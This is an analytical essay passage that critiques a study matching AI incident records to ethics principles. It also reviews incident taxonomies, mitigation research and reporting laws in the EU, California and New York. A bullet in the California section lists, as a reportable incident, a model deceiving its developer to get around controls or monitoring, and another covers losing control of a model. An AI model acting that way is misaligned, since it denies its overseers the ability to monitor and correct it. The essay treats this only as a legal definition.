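1. Ethics guidelines have had little effect, probably because they are too vague to act on.
2. The problems in real incidents match the leading principles in the guidelines, so the principles cover the right subjects.
3. Guideline writers can therefore study the incidents behind each principle to make it concrete.

Wei and Zhou rely on earlier critics for the claim that guidelines are too vague, and don't test any guideline themselves. Better evidence comes from a review they use later in the paper, in which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents with ethical principles for AI and found that the same word often stood for different demands. Transparency, for example, meant in some documents that developers should disclose source code, and in others that they should disclose the system's limitations, its use of data or the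 investments behind it. Only three of the 84 documents were aimed specifically at developers or designers, which may explain some of the vagueness.

Guidelines may also have little effect because nobody enforces them. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, points out that they have no binding force, and that organisations can publish principles to avoid legal regulation. If that is the main problem, a company could ignore a precise guideline as easily as a vague one. Precision would still help anyone turning the guideline into law, since a regulator can hardly penalise a company for breaking a rule that doesn't specify what to do.

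Lupo also found that guidelines rarely provided for learning from failures. Of the 108 documents he examined, three mentioned incident investigation, and none explained who should collect incident data and how to assess it. Wei and Zhou were therefore right that guideline writers had neglected incident records as a possible source.

### Do the incidents match the principles?

Wei and Zhou compared their results with the three most frequent principles in the 2019 review: transparency, justice and fairness, and non-maleficence (avoiding harm). But Jobin and colleagues found responsibility in as many documents as non-maleficence, so the two tie for third place. The last column below shows which of Wei and Zhou's eight issues is closest to each principle.

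| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Closest ethical issues |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | None |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | Racial discrimination, gender discrimination, unfair algorithm |
| Non-maleficence | 60 (71%) | Physical safety, mental health |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | None |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | Privacy |

Two of the five leading principles therefore match none of the issues Wei and Zhou identified, and the most common issue, bad performance, does not clearly match any of the five.

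Wei and Zhou write that a lack of transparency has led to numerous incidents of poor performance or malicious use, because when even developers can't explain how a system works, they can't predict what it will do. This is plausible, but Wei and Zhou coded what went wrong and not why, so the claim rests on their own reading of the cases. In one example, which they cite under unfair algorithms, teachers complained that they could not understand the system that rated them "unsatisfactory". To test the claim, coders would have to record for each incident whether anyone could have explained the system's behaviour, and whether an explanation would have prevented the harm.

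Coded categories support the other two pairings, since discrimination and physical safety are both common in the sample. However, the two principles are so broad that almost any harmful incident would match one of them. In the 2019 review, justice and fairness includes equality, access and the right to challenge a decision, while non-maleficence includes security, prevention and harm to body or mind.

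Wei and Zhou also point out that physical safety ranks third among the issues, just as non-maleficence ranks third among the principles. This match means little, since there is no reason to expect a count of documents that mention a principle to produce the same order as a count of reported failures.

A mismatch between incidents and guidelines would be more useful to a guideline writer than a match, because it could reveal a subject that guidelines neglect. Lupo found one in the AIAAIC repository, where surveillance made up 7.7% of the recorded issues and discrimination 12.2%. Only 13% of the 108 guidelines dealt with surveillance, compared with 80% for discrimination.

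Wei and Zhou draw one practical recommendation from the comparison, which is that developers of language/vision models should pay special attention to racial discrimination because those models have the most cases of it (10). The published figures can't confirm that ranking, because they don't break down identity authentication cases by issue, and that area could have more.

Wei and Zhou acknowledge that they have not produced usable rules. In their limitations section, they write that "considerably more work is needed" on both the theory and practice of the guidelines, and they call their study a first step.

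### What a rule for self-driving cars would require

Of the 17 autonomous driving incidents, 14 concern physical safety. A carmaker that follows a general principle of safety already knows that its cars should not hurt people. The count adds little to that principle, because a rule has to specify what someone must do differently.

One of the incidents involved a Tesla that mistook red lettering for a traffic light. Before writing a rule to prevent similar errors, a regulator would need several facts that the labels leave out:

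| Missing fact | How it could change the rule |
|---|---|
| Cause | If the software confuses lettering with signals, the rule could require tests with misleading signs. If drivers expect too much of the software, better instructions or driver monitoring might help more. |
| Conditions | If the error occurs only at night or on certain roads, the rule could restrict use there. |
| Miles driven | One such error every thousand miles might justify a ban, while one every billion miles might not justify any new rule. |
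| Who could have prevented it | The duty could fall on the carmaker, the driver or the authority that puts up road signs. |

The history of road safety shows that even a very large number of deaths does not determine which rule to adopt. By Lupo's account, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads in 1966. Safety efforts had usually tried to prevent collisions through better roads and brakes, driver education and traffic laws. From the late 1960s, the view spread that some crashes were unavoidable, so manufacturers should make them survivable with seat belts and airbags. The death toll contributed to this change, but the new rules also depended on a judgement about what could be prevented and by whom.

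Lupo's account of aviation gives a good example of what Wei and Zhou hope for. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for international air travel, wrote language requirements for pilots and air traffic controllers based on an analysis of seven incidents between 1976 and 2001 in which 1,460 people died. It created a six-level scale and intended everyone involved in international flights to reach at least level 4. An airline can test its staff against that standard, which it could not do with a general principle of clear communication. Seven cases were enough because the analysis identified a specific problem that training and testing could address.

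### Recording causes, harms and remedies

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies that supply some of the facts missing from Wei and Zhou's labels. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews two that complement each other. Coders use the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) to record what a system was for, what technology it used, and what technical fault led to the incident, marking each entry as known or potential. The harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur.

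For the Tesla case, a coder using GMF could enter autonomous driving as the goal, image recognition as the method, and confusion between lettering and signals as a potential failure. With the CSET taxonomy, the coder could record whether anyone was hurt or only might have been. A regulator would know more about the cause and the harm, but would still need the number of miles driven and a judgement about who should have acted. No one has applied either taxonomy to the whole database, so a regulator can't yet use either one to compare all its incidents.

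Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Revising the list would solve that problem but make new counts harder to compare with old ones. Updating Wei and Zhou's 13 application areas would involve the same trade-off.

Other researchers have studied what organisations did after a failure. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, collected 9,705 media articles about AI incidents and extracted explicit responses from 6,893 of them. They began with an MIT list of 23 kinds of mitigation, which came from 13 published frameworks. The list did not cover everything in the articles, so they added nine kinds in four new groups:

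- correcting or restricting a system
- legal and regulatory enforcement
- financial and market measures
- avoidance and denial

Of the 23,994 labels they assigned, 9,629 (40%) were for responses missing from the original list. This is good evidence for Wei and Zhou's general idea, because it shows that real cases can reveal things people who write frameworks have overlooked.

It is weaker evidence about which remedies work, despite the paper's title. Denial, for instance, may protect a company's reputation without preventing another failure. Even a sensible response, such as withdrawing a feature, is only a possible rule until someone checks whether the problem stopped. Checking would require combining Popchanovska and colleagues' labels with data on what happened afterwards.

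### What lawmakers can learn from databases

Lupo examined three public databases to see what they could offer lawmakers. He concluded that they provide useful information on the problems AI is causing, including the sector, location and type of technology involved. They can also help lawmakers anticipate problems with uses of AI that are still rare. For example, discrimination incidents occurred in 56% of the 25 sectors in the AIAAIC repository, so lawmakers can expect similar problems if more courts adopt AI.

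Lupo rated the incident databases' quality and reliability as only moderate. Contributors decide what to submit, editors decide how to classify it, and nobody outside the organisations that run the databases holds them to account. These flaws matter more for a law than for a voluntary guideline, because a company that has to pay to comply with a rule can challenge the evidence for it.

It is also hard to show that databases have influenced any law. Lupo suggests, but does not demonstrate, that the case of COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending that critics accused of racial bias, may have encouraged the European Commission to classify criminal risk assessment as high-risk. If he is right, one well-publicised case influenced the Commission without anyone counting incidents.

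### Reporting duties in law

Lupo expected official reports to be more dependable than public databases. The European Commission had proposed a reporting duty in its draft AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before Wei and Zhou posted their preprint. California and New York have since passed reporting laws for developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
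|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| What they must report | "Serious incidents" | "Critical safety incidents" | The same as in California |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | |
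| Position in December 2026 | Main rules for high-risk systems postponed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The New York deadline and the two American starting dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Under the EU definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, a serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
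- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The 15-day period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident.

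The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The main requirements now apply from December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the postponement applies to the chapter on high-risk systems. The reporting duty is in a different chapter, but it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't bind anyone before December 2027.

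Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

California's definition is narrower in most respects. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
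- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Few if any of Wei and Zhou's 150 incidents would meet this definition. The two American laws do not cover a biased recruitment tool or a factory robot that injures a worker unless a frontier model is involved. The EU rules are closer to Wei and Zhou's subject because they cover breaches of fundamental rights as well as injuries. But the 2026 amendments moved machinery to a part of the Act with fewer obligations (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so the authorities may learn less about factory robots.

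### What official reports could add

Companies can know about failures that no journalist has heard of, and they have logs, software versions and test results that outsiders lack. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause for a final report. For a self-driving car, these reports could provide the cause of an error but not the miles driven.

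Companies can report only what they notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so complaints from users remain important. Some harms may also be hard to recognise from inside a company, such as discrimination that becomes clear only when many rejected applicants compare their experiences.

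The reports go to authorities, not to public databases. The AI Act also has a confidentiality article, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists as already in force. Unless the authorities publish at least summaries, guideline writers outside government will still have to rely mainly on press reports.

The EU definition of a serious incident also leaves out near misses, which the AI Incident Database accepts. If the Tesla that misread red lettering hurt nobody and damaged nothing, its mistake would not count, although a regulator could learn as much about the software from it as from a fatal crash with the same cause. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, because small harms can add up and a near miss can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. That would mean more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports.
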